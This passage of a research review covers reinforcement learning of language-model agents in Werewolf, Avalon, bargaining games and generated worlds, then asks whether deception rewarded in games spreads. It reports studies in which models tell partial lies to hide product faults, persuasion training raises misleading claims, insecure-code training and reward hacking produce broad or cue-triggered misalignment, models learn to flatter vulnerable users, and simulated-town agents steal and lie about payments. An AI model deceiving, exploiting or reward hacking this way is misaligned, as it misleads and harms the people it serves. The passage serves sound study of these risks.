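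Keeping the role fixed in Avalon showed that the game's result can work as a reward when it depends mainly on one decision. The only role that improved steadily was the Assassin, who can still win a lost game by correctly guessing which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin said little during the game, often just agreeing with the others, and then made its guess at the end.

The findings may differ because the two projects started with different models. He and colleagues began RL with a model that had already been trained to imitate winning play, while Zhang and colleagues used general chat models. Neither project isolates the effect of this difference, since He and colleagues report no run that skips imitation. The games, opponents and training methods also differ.

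Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded narrower skills. One reward was for identifying hidden roles from a transcript, and a model with seven billion weights improved from about 55% to 78% accuracy in Avalon. Another reward was for influencing a vote on who should go on a mission. The other players voted before and after the learner spoke, so the researchers could measure the effect of its message. The share of votes that ended as the learner intended rose by 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points in five models.

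Zhang and colleagues then trained whole teams with a reward that combined role identification, influence on votes and useful events such as expelling an opponent. The win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to almost 100%. With nine players, the trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of games against werewolves run by nine different models. The researchers treat winning as an independent test because the reward did not include it, but the test is less independent than they suggest because villagers win by expelling opponents, which the reward did include.

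Their evidence is also preliminary. They call one of their training curves a "placeholder" for an unfinished run. They say that invited people gave 178 ratings of complete games, but their description of a later check implies that the model Qwen3.7-Plus gave some of those ratings.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, still needed a model as judge even though the game's rules determine the winner. In their system, OMAR, one model plays every role. In Werewolf, the winning side earns 1 and the losing side 0, and players who leave the game early have their reward reduced. One side wins even if every player talks nonsense, so the models can be rewarded for nonsense. Their models repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 check every turn for natural wording, some reasoning and the right format, and gave no reward for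 a turn that failed the check. They also began with imitation and stopped runs that went wrong, and training failed without these measures.

With them, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues also report that the trained model hid its identity in 59% of cases when its werewolf survived to the end, and in 35% when its werewolf did not. This suggests that hiding helps a werewolf survive, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to hide, because there is no comparison with the model before training.

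In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on everyday conflicts, with GPT-5 providing the reward. The trained model scored higher for seeking compromise, with a GPT-5 model again as the judge. In one example, it proposed fried chicken that night and promised to go to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ends before then, so the model never has to keep its promise.

### Bargaining

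Negotiations can also have a reward that code computes, because the final deal has a definite value to each side. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a four-billion-weight model on six kinds of negotiation. In the two price games, Craigslist and Marketplace, the buyer's reward is

r = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

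where the two limits mark the range within which the sides bargain. If the range is $60 to $100 and they agree on $70, the buyer earns 0.75 and a rewarded seller would earn 0.25.

Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of six games. The copies averaged 0.619 on the games they were trained on, up from 0.389 before training. This was close to GPT-4.1's 0.625 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708. The researchers then tested every copy on all six games. The table shows the results for the two price games, a job interview with five issues to settle, and a calendar game about when to hold a meeting.

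| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job interview | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job interview | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.594 | 0.373 |
| Calendar | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.540 |

Training on one price game made the model much better at the other but worse at the job interview. Bargaining over a price is zero-sum, but in the job interview both sides can benefit by trading an issue they care little about for one they care about more. A model that has learned only to hold out on price might miss such trades.

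One model can still learn several kinds of bargaining. Hua and colleagues trained a single copy on all six games in turn. It averaged 0.627 when they chose the order to limit how much training on one game hurt performance on another, and 0.562 when they chose the order to make this effect worse.

The Craigslist game also offers some evidence that RL on results needs a competent starting point. RL alone failed to improve the original model, which rarely tried the aggressive opening offers that earn high rewards in the game. After the model had imitated examples of such bargaining, RL improved it.

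### Social understanding or skill at a game?

These models' guesses about hidden roles are the best evidence that they learn to understand other players. In Zhang and colleagues' version of Werewolf, training raised a model's score for identifying the werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 after the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests that the model had learned to use what players said and did, since a better answer format would have helped equally on both days. He and colleagues also found better voting in new games, which supports the same interpretation.

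The gains from training are selective. In a 17-game tournament that He and colleagues entered, RL improved their models' ratings in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining. It made no significant difference in the other three categories, which include bluffing games. In Hua and colleagues' study, skills carried over mainly between games with a similar structure. These results are more consistent with models learning a collection of useful habits than a general understanding of other people's aims, which should help in most social situations.

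A small change in the rules can remove an agent's advantage. MaKTO's largest model won 65% of its games against GPT-4o in the version of Werewolf it had trained on. When Ye and colleagues replaced the Guard, who protects other players at night, with a Hunter, who can shoot someone on leaving the game, the model won 46% against GPT-4o. They still describe it as generalising well because it beat the models that had only imitated people.

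A stronger test would put a trained model on a team with people, who will not copy its speeches or share its habits. Ye and colleagues came closest in 30 games of Werewolf that mixed people and models at random. Their trained model, MaKTO, won 61.8% of its games and the human players averaged 54%, but the reported uncertainty of 8.3 points is larger than the difference.

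## What do open-ended worlds add?

Agents can run out of things to learn from the games and task-writing loops described so far. Developers hope that open-ended worlds will keep producing situations worth learning from.

### When is a world open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turn this idea into a formal definition. They consider a system that produces a sequence of "artifacts" and an observer who tries to predict them. The artifacts could be successive versions of a policy or successive days in a simulated town. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

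E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E averages over chance. For someone who stopped watching the town on day 10, there is always a later day that is harder to predict than day 20. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so someone who watched until day 19 predicts day 20 better than someone who stopped on day 10. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

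Random static on a television fails this test. Once observers know how often each shade appears, the static shows them nothing new. Repeatedly switching to channels with unrelated kinds of static fails too, because each channel is new but the earlier ones don't help observers predict the next.

Kuhn poker is not open-ended if the artifacts are a learner's successive policies, because these stop changing once the learner settles at the equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player that cycles forever is not open-ended either, because anyone who has seen the cycle can predict the next move. Go also has fixed rules, yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers. Its later versions kept playing winning moves that experts did not expect, and people improved by studying them. A game with a limited set of strategies can therefore still produce new ones for longer than anyone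 can follow.

A world whose inhabitants keep changing the situation could stay both novel and learnable for longer. Suppose the people of a simulated town open a market, then offer credit, then pass a law about unpaid debts. Each situation is new, but understanding the market makes credit easier to understand. If the inhabitants also learn, the best way to deal with each of them keeps changing. But the town stops being novel if its council holds the same meeting every day, and it isn't learnable if its inhabitants act at random.

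Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority because people want discoveries they can understand and use. For training, the relevant observer is the model being trained, since a simulated town can interest its designers without teaching the model anything.

### XLand: worlds, goals and other players

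Before language models became common agents, DeepMind built a large generated world called XLand. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained neural networks there that saw through a simulated camera and had no language model inside. Each task combined three generated parts:

- *A world.* A program assembled a landscape from three-dimensional tiles and placed cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in it. Each player had a gadget that either froze an object for five seconds or removed an object or player for three.
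- *A goal for each player.* The program built goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Players saw only their own goals.
- *Co-players.* These came from a pool of agents that included earlier generations of the learner.

An episode lasted 900 steps, or two minutes of play, and a player earned a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal was met. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. If the hider is in view for 300 steps, the seeker earns 300 and the hider 600. Other combinations of goals produced cooperative games or games in which the players' interests partly overlapped.

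Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach anything, so the system tested each proposal first. It played ten episodes with the learner and ten with a player that acted at random, and accepted the task only if all of these were true:

1. The learner rarely got a high score.
2. The learner usually beat the random player by some margin.
3. The random player did badly.

With one illustrative choice of thresholds, the learner must beat the random player by more than 2 points in all ten episodes without ever scoring above 450, and the random player must average less than 5. This filter compares the learner with a weaker player, whereas regret compares it with a stronger one.

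The thresholds also changed during training. Several learners trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one clearly outperformed another across the range of test tasks, the system replaced the weaker learner's weights and settings with copies of the stronger one's, then altered the settings slightly. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never practised. This is a low bar, since satisfying the goal for one step is enough, but it shows that the agent could pursue unfamiliar goals. Choosing tasks in this way worked much better than drawing them at random.

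A later agent, AdA, trained in XLand2, which had 25 billion task variants, but Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the network, so they call the system open-ended only over that period. XLand also resets after every episode, so a co-player cannot leave behind a building or a debt that the learner must deal with in the next one.

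### Generated worlds for language models

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the Gemini language model trained to play three-dimensional video games. The agent sees the screen as a person would and produces text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Its training environments included seven commercial games and three research worlds. Most of the gameplay data came from people, and the model first learned to imitate it.

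SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new world without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. The worlds can come from Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a text description and updates the picture as the player moves. Genie 3 could supply an almost unlimited number of worlds, but the reward comes from a model's judgement rather than from a rule that code can check. The SIMA Team measured performance in two unfamiliar games, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, but assessed the agent only qualitatively in Genie 3's worlds.

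The agent is alone in those worlds. Genie 3 supports only a single user, according to The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation*. The task-setting and scoring models affect what the agent learns, but they do not act in the world with it.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates workplaces instead of landscapes. The system collects web data on a theme, such as flight booking, and builds a database from it. A coding agent then writes tools to read and change the data. The researchers kept 1,978 of these environments, with 19,822 tools. To create a task, a language model either turns a sequence of tool calls into a request or writes a request and a program that solves it. The system keeps the task if a test agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts.

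Dong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate 40,000 examples from a stronger model and then with RL. Code checks the answers to some tasks, and a language model judges the others against a list of criteria. Between rounds of training, a diagnostic agent looks for patterns in the model's failures and requests more tasks that target them. The environments contain no other learners, and the model that writes the tasks is not trained either, so Agent-World is closer to a fixed proposer whose instructions change between rounds than to a society of learning agents.

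The average score on four kinds of tool-use task rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments grew from zero to 1,978. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments. The original Qwen3-8B also averages 18.4%, so the gain seems to include the effect of imitating a stronger model as well as that of adding environments. Half of the gain came from web search alone, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

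Two rounds of diagnosis and targeted training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on one set of tool-use tests and from 29.5% to 38.1% on a set of database tasks. Judging by the scores, there are only about 21 database tasks, so the larger gain is fewer than two additional tasks solved. The researchers compare the model before and after each round, which cannot separate the benefit of diagnosis from that of further training.

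Dong and colleagues' results on a third benchmark, τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, need correction. They report an average of 61.8% for their smaller model, but its scores on the three parts of the test average 54.6%. For most other models, the reported average matches the scores on the three parts. Even 54.6% is well above the 38.5% of ScaleEnv-8B, the best earlier model of that size trained in programmed environments among those whose three scores they report in full.

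### A learned simulator for several players

*Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) introduced a simulator that could bring several learners into a generated world. Odyssey, the company Cameron leads, based it on the shooting game GoldenEye. Up to four people or programs can play together.

One neural network tracks the shared state, such as each player's position and health, and predicts how the players' actions will change it. A second network draws the scene from each player's viewpoint. Because the state is separate from the pictures, a player who walks out of sight still has a definite position. Cameron says earlier systems struggled to keep the world consistent when players moved out of sight. Developers can also edit the state directly to create new levels.

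So far Agora-1 is a playable preview. Cameron proposes training competing and cooperating agents entirely inside it and letting the agents and the simulator improve each other, but he reports no agent trained this way. He also describes the current state model as relatively simple. The original GoldenEye game already computes exactly what happens next, so a learned simulator would be more valuable if it could produce worlds whose rules nobody has written. Odyssey presents producing such worlds as a research aim.

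### Towns that nobody trains in

The best-known many-agent worlds use only models that had already been trained. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues ran 25 characters in a small town called Smallville. One character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party, and others passed on the invitation and attended. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran groups of up to about a thousand agents in Minecraft and reported that they took up different occupations and spread a religion that the researchers had introduced.

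The Emergence World simulation also observes finished models, over a longer period. Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes five separate towns with ten agents each. The agents had the same roles and starting conditions in every town, but different language models controlled them. They kept diaries, voted on proposals and had to earn energy to survive. They had access to more than 120 tools, live news and New York's current weather.

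| Models in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten survived 15 days |
| A mixture | 352 | Seven died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died after about 4 days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |

The Claude town looks peaceful, but its voting was oddly uniform, with 98% of votes in favour of the proposal. Gizmodo reports this as 98% of proposals passing, which is a different measure.

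In autumn 2026, researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs observed already-trained models in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a three-hour test with 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the colony then abandoned many of its plans. Four agents spent 11 minutes choosing one of them to apply one piece of fertiliser to one block of wheat. The simulation would quickly stop being novel if such meetings filled the rest of it.

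The researchers also set ten GPT agents against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a team game of attack and defence. When a faulty tool prevented the agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents found workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In another game, Mindustry, GPT teams won six of seven matches. Two equally good teams would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that either model is better.

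A third project, RuneBench, uses a recreation of the 2004 version of the online game RuneScape. PlayGround.ru, a Russian gaming site, reports that RuneBench's creator, Max Bittker, opened a persistent server where hundreds of agents gather resources and trade. The project again observes models that have already been trained. Wood and raw fish soon lost most of their value because the agents could collect them with almost no effort. Groups of agents fought over scarcer resources, such as the mineral runite.

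Bittker also ran a closed market with 24 agents as miners, smiths and alchemists. Each side of a trade had to hand over its goods or gold without knowing whether the other would do the same. An agent running Grok 4.6 took armour without paying, blamed a frozen script, and reached second place in total gold. Another, running Gemini 4 Argon, made similar excuses to delay its payments. Claude agents were often too trusting, though some tried to fix the price of ore and accidentally posted their plan in public chat.

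### What the crime counts measure

Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's (683 against 183), but its agents lived much longer. Gemini's ten agents averaged about 4.6 crimes each per day over 15 days. Grok's averaged about the same over roughly four days, or more if some died early. The mixed town's count levelled off when seven of its agents died, so its lower total is poor evidence for Emergence AI's suggestion that a mixture of models may limit disorder.

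The setting also affects the counts, since agents can only commit arson if the simulation gives them a tool for it. Emergence AI's rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the simulation offered punching, intimidation and arson as tools. The agents also needed energy, so the rules could conflict with survival. A fair test of how much the models' own tendencies matter would vary the tools, the energy supply and the wording of the rules, then check whether the models still rank in the same order.

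The report does not explain how the program decided what counted as a crime, as Gizmodo also notes. It is unclear, for example, whether ten thefts from one house counted as one crime or ten, or how the program detected deception. The other measures were death rates, council votes and the number of blog posts (Euronews, 2026), none of which shows whether a particular act was a crime or a misunderstanding of a tool.

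The published figures come from one "representative" run. Emergence AI says it ran each town several times and that the numbers varied but the overall pattern stayed the same. It doesn't give the number of runs or the range of results. The ten agents in a town also aren't independent tests, because one theft can provoke retaliation and raise the whole town's count. Publishing the totals from every run would be a simple improvement.

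Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in their own. Emergence AI suggests they learned bad norms from their neighbours. They might also have been defending themselves, or reacting to shortages the other agents had caused. Nobody trained their weights, so the change was in their memories and circumstances. The company says it makes no causal claims about the models, but elsewhere in the report it calls safety "an ecosystem property", a much stronger conclusion than this comparison supports.

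Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the project's researchers think the agents committed crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. Grok's 183 crimes in the first four days do not fit this explanation well.

### What stands between these worlds and training

Someone could in principle use rewards to update the weights of agents in such a town, but a single episode would take an enormous amount of computation. He and colleagues made 180 updates to train their Werewolf model and played each deal eight times. With 15-day towns, the same plan would need eight towns of ten agents for one group of comparable episodes. At Emergence World's normal speed, 180 updates in sequence would take 2,700 days, or more than seven years. Dropping the live news and weather would allow a faster clock, but the agents would still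 have to read and write a lot of text.

Rewards also arrive late. If a farmer plants a crop that saves the town 1,000 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the planting's credit to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of the reward. A factor of 1 keeps the full value but gives equal credit to the thousand actions in between, including useless ones. XLand avoided much of this problem by giving a reward at every step where the goal was met. A town has no equally obvious measure of success at each step. If the reward only penalized crime, the GPT-5 Mini town, where everyone died, would score almost as high as the Claude town.

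A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent helped. Suppose ten agents contribute independently and equally to the variation in a town's score. Each agent's behaviour then explains a tenth of that variation, and the rest is noise for training that agent. The agent would need roughly ten times as many episodes to learn from the shared score as from a score for its own contribution, or roughly 50 times as many in a town of 50 agents.

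One way to measure an action's effect is to replay part of the simulation with only that action changed. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their hidden-role games by having players vote before and after a speech. In a persistent world, a replay requires a saved copy of the whole world, including every agent's memory. Even then, the language models may produce different text on the second run and change what happens in the town, so researchers would have to average over several replays. If the agents are also learning, older results may no longer apply to them. On an open server like Bittker's, researchers also can't return the other participants to an earlier state.

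Shorter episodes would ease all of these problems. RuneBench measures how much experience an agent gains in 30 minutes of game time. Code can calculate that score, and researchers could start many such episodes from the same saved position. Bittker argues that developers can optimise models for anything they can measure accurately. But half-hour episodes would teach agents little about keeping a promise for a week, and teaching that is one of the main reasons to build a persistent world.

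### Which abilities have researchers measured?

The strongest evidence from training is about how agents perform in unfamiliar settings. Agents trained in XLand handled new landscapes and goals. Another 100 million training steps, about half an hour of computation, greatly improved their performance on new tasks that agents starting from scratch often failed to learn at all. Stooke and colleagues also saw agents cooperate more as training progressed. These agents had no language, so the results do not show that language models would learn to cooperate in the same way.

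For language models, the evidence comes mainly from single agents using tools. Agent-World's tasks took more than 20 turns on average. Its smaller model scored 30.5% on Claw-Eval, a test of practical assistant work that was not part of its training, compared with 25.6% for the original Qwen3-8B. SIMA 2's tests in new games measure similar adaptation in visual worlds, but they are weaker evidence of what RL in a generated world can add because the agent learned mostly from human play.

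None of these projects measured whether training in a persistent society improves negotiation between agents that will meet again, cooperation over weeks, or the ability to build working institutions. Researchers could use the simulated towns to test these abilities even if training inside them remains too expensive. They could place a model in several towns before and after training it elsewhere, with the same prompts and neighbours each time, and compare how well it keeps agreements and helps the town survive.

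## Does deception rewarded in a game spread outside it?

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf reward players for misleading others, since a werewolf that admits its role usually loses. Developers could later use the same weights in an assistant that sells products or gives medical advice. Whether that assistant also deceives its users depends on what the model learned from the game.

### Skill, tendency and self-image

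Training in a game that rewards deception might make a model better at deceiving, make it more inclined to deceive, or change the character its answers express, such as a helpful assistant or a cheat. These possibilities need separate tests, and the last does not require the model to be conscious.

| What could spread | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Skill at deceiving | Told to deceive someone in a new setting, the trained model succeeds more often than the original |
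| Tendency to deceive | Given a motive to deceive but no instruction to, the trained model does so more often |
| A changed self-image | The trained model behaves worse on questions that have nothing to do with games and offer no motive to deceive |

All of these comparisons also need a control model.

Language models have much of the skill of deception before any game training. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares people with language-model agents at Mafia, another name for Werewolf. The agents had not been trained on the game, but the paper concludes from 35 of their games that they deceived better than people did. Ye and colleagues ran Werewolf games in which experienced players judged whether each of the other players was human. They were right 76.6% of the time about GPT-4o, 53.0% about a model trained only to imitate human games, and 48.9% about MaKTO, which had also trained by playing.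 Most of the ability to pass as human therefore came from imitation.

The skill that RL adds may also be narrow, since the hidden players in the study by He and colleagues improved against their training opponent but not against an unfamiliar one. A greater tendency to deceive would matter more than greater skill, because a model that can already deceive could do so more often without learning anything new.

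### An assistant with bad news to hide

He and colleagues tested this tendency directly by running their four-billion-weight model through 290 dialogues from AI-LieDar, a test by Su and colleagues (2025) in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the person asking questions and judged the answers. A partial lie conceals the problem or equivocates about it without stating a falsehood.

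| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning play | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of RL | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates of RL | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The untrained model would confidently deny that a product had any known issues. After imitation training, its replies were about half as long, and it more often named the problem, such as a faulty zipper. RL then lowered outright falsehoods by another 16 points (95% interval 9 to 23), but partial lies rose by 18 points and the share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly.

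The fall in falsehoods is not reassuring, because the other person learned the truth no more often. Some form of deception occurred in 74% of dialogues after imitation and 76% at the end of RL. If the assistant distracts a customer from the zipper, the customer still buys a bag that won't close, and will find it harder to prove that anyone lied. In the games, hidden players had shifted towards the same kind of deception, which is hard to disprove.

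The figures also don't prove that the games did harm. The total amount of deception hardly changed during RL and was lower at the end than in the untrained model. There was no control model, so RL on harmless conversations might have produced the same shift. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a finding by Milkowski and Weninger that language models deceive mostly by equivocating, so the trained model may have moved towards a common pattern. The trained model also stayed silent on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation. In dialogues with five replies each, silences at that rate could affect almost one dialogue in five, and a judge might mistake them for concealment.

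The test measures neither the skill nor the self-image. He et al. do not report how often the simulated person ended up with a false belief, or how the model answered questions where it had nothing to hide. Partial lies are also hard to judge from text alone, since tact and concealment can produce the same sentence. Examining the model's internal activity may help. *Lies We Can See* describes work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), who detected deception this way in a game based on Among Us.

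### Customers, voters and readers

Deception can also increase without anyone asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience while instructing them to stay faithful to the facts. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of twenty people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, explained what they thought of both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought.

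The researchers used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used GPT-4o to check 1,024 new messages per task for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the results of text feedback as percentages. An original model playing against itself would win half the time.

| Task | Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Win rate against the original | 50 | 50.5 | 50 | 55.9 |
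| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Win rate against the original | 50 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.9 |
| Elections | Figures missing from the source | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media | Win rate against the original | 50 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.4 |
| Social media | Figures missing from the source | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
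| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the Llama model trained without text feedback and the deception figure from the one trained with it. The abstract's election figures also come from different models. The 14.0% rise amounts to only about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

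The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49. One post on a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. Llama's posts won more readers, but fewer of them contained unsupported figures. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with biographies, the models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

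El and Zou's measure of disinformation is also narrower than the word suggests. GPT-4o judged whether a text contained numbers that were not in the prompt, so a true number from elsewhere would count, while an invented story without numbers would not. For sales, the test was whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct. This tests only indirectly for false claims, such as the one that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description never mentioned.

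The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4o's judgements for each question. They agreed with 18 on each of four questions and 16 on the fifth. This sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which matters because GPT-4o flagged only 1% to 3% of sales pitches. False alarms alone would not explain the rise in flagged posts from Qwen, because they should have affected the original model's posts too.

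Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices, so its persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to human ones. It's unclear whether deception persuaded them, because the researchers don't report whether misleading pitches won more often than honest ones.

El and Zou tested each model only on the task it was trained for, using new products, candidates and articles. Their results therefore concern a tendency to mislead within a task, although their paper's subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment", which usually refers to bad behaviour that spreads much more widely.

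The study suggests that a reward for winning an audience's approval can make misleading claims more common even when the instructions forbid them. A debate or negotiation game with such a reward would carry the same risk. The comparison with Werewolf is weaker because the game requires werewolves to lie. The sales model learned to disregard an instruction, which may be worse if it spreads to other settings. Werewolf players can also question a speaker and compare accounts, but the simulated customers only chose between two messages.

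### When cheating spreads

The best-known evidence for a changed self-image comes from a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One interpretation of this emergent misalignment is that the models learned to play a generally malicious assistant, because such a character would write insecure code.

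Those models had imitated examples, but in a study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from reward hacking in the kind of RL environments the company uses to train its products. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour spread to both safety tests and realistic agent tasks. It adds that the Anthropic study would be hard to reproduce because the models are closed and the study gives limited detail about their training.

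The reward-hacking results are the strongest reason to think that RL in a game could change a model's wider behaviour. But reward hacking is more like exploiting a bug in the game's code than like bluffing. A reward hacker earns reward in a way the designers did not intend, while lying is part of how a werewolf is meant to play. If models infer a character from the behaviour that training rewards, bluffing could fit a good player as well as a liar. The studies of insecure code and reward hacking cannot show which of these characters a model would learn from a game.

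Dubiński and colleagues also show that a test can easily miss the effect. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when the same questions required an answer in a template that looked like Python code. With the template, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training mixture was insecure code.

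The cue that triggers misalignment can be an ordinary topic, such as fish. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes that contained both fish and poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when it was a road trip. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation did not remove cue-triggered misalignment from models trained on insecure code.

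Developers would usually mix game training with other kinds, so any effect of the games could go unnoticed in the same way. A model might seem honest in ordinary conversation but still deceive when a task involves secret information, rival teams or a vote. AI-LieDar gives models a motive to deceive but does not systematically vary these cues. A better test would present the same faulty product in two settings, an ordinary shop and a contest between sales teams.

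### Why safety training helps in one setting and not another

Most chat models have had safety training, which teaches them to avoid harmful answers. Eshuijs and colleagues found that whether this keeps later RL from teaching manipulation depends on the environment. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to satisfy simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to advice or opinions they wanted to hear, even when these were bad for them. The others valued sound answers.

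In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the reply includes "Go for it!" The reward was a language model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. A different model scored how harmful each reply was. Exploitation is how much more harmful the replies to gameable users were than the replies to other users. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that exploitation always rose with model size, and −1 that it always fell.

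| Environment | The model's role | Correlation of size with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Coach for people with ongoing problems, such as drug abuse | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant for people considering something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant for people with strong political views | +0.72 |

To explain the reversal, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step. Casting the model as a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that of Therapy Talk only after they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting that a user's tone invites flattery.

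The protection in Therapy Talk came from safety training, not model size. Two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models. Safety training can protect a model during RL because RL reinforces only what the model already does. Each run produced about 3,000 replies, half of them to gameable users. If a model encouraged smoking in one of every 10,000 replies to these users, the chance of even one such reply appearing in a run would be only about 14%, and RL could not reinforce a reply that never appeared.

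A model's starting behaviour is still a poor guide to how it ends up. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights all began Therapy Talk with no measurable exploitation, but the 4-billion-weight model ended up exploiting users more than two even smaller models did. Most safety benchmarks also failed to predict the outcome, but a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, predicted exploitation well in Action Advice.

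Safety training probably offers less protection in a hidden-role game. Models lie readily when playing a werewolf, so the first few games already contain successful lies for RL to reinforce. Many projects also start by training the model to imitate winning players, which teaches it their lies even if it would not have told them itself. With the simulated users, the model often had a safe way to earn a high reward, such as asking a thoughtful question. A werewolf has few honest ways to win, though it can keep quiet or mislead without stating falsehoods.

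Eshuijs and colleagues used simulated users and measured behaviour only in the environments where they trained the models. Their results suggest that a game's wording could affect what a model learns, but they do not show whether the model would behave the same way outside the game.

### Is bluffing different because everyone agrees to it?

Ye and colleagues argue that deception in Werewolf is an accepted part of the game, like bluffing in poker, and "fundamentally different from real-world deception". They add that developers should keep these abilities within games.

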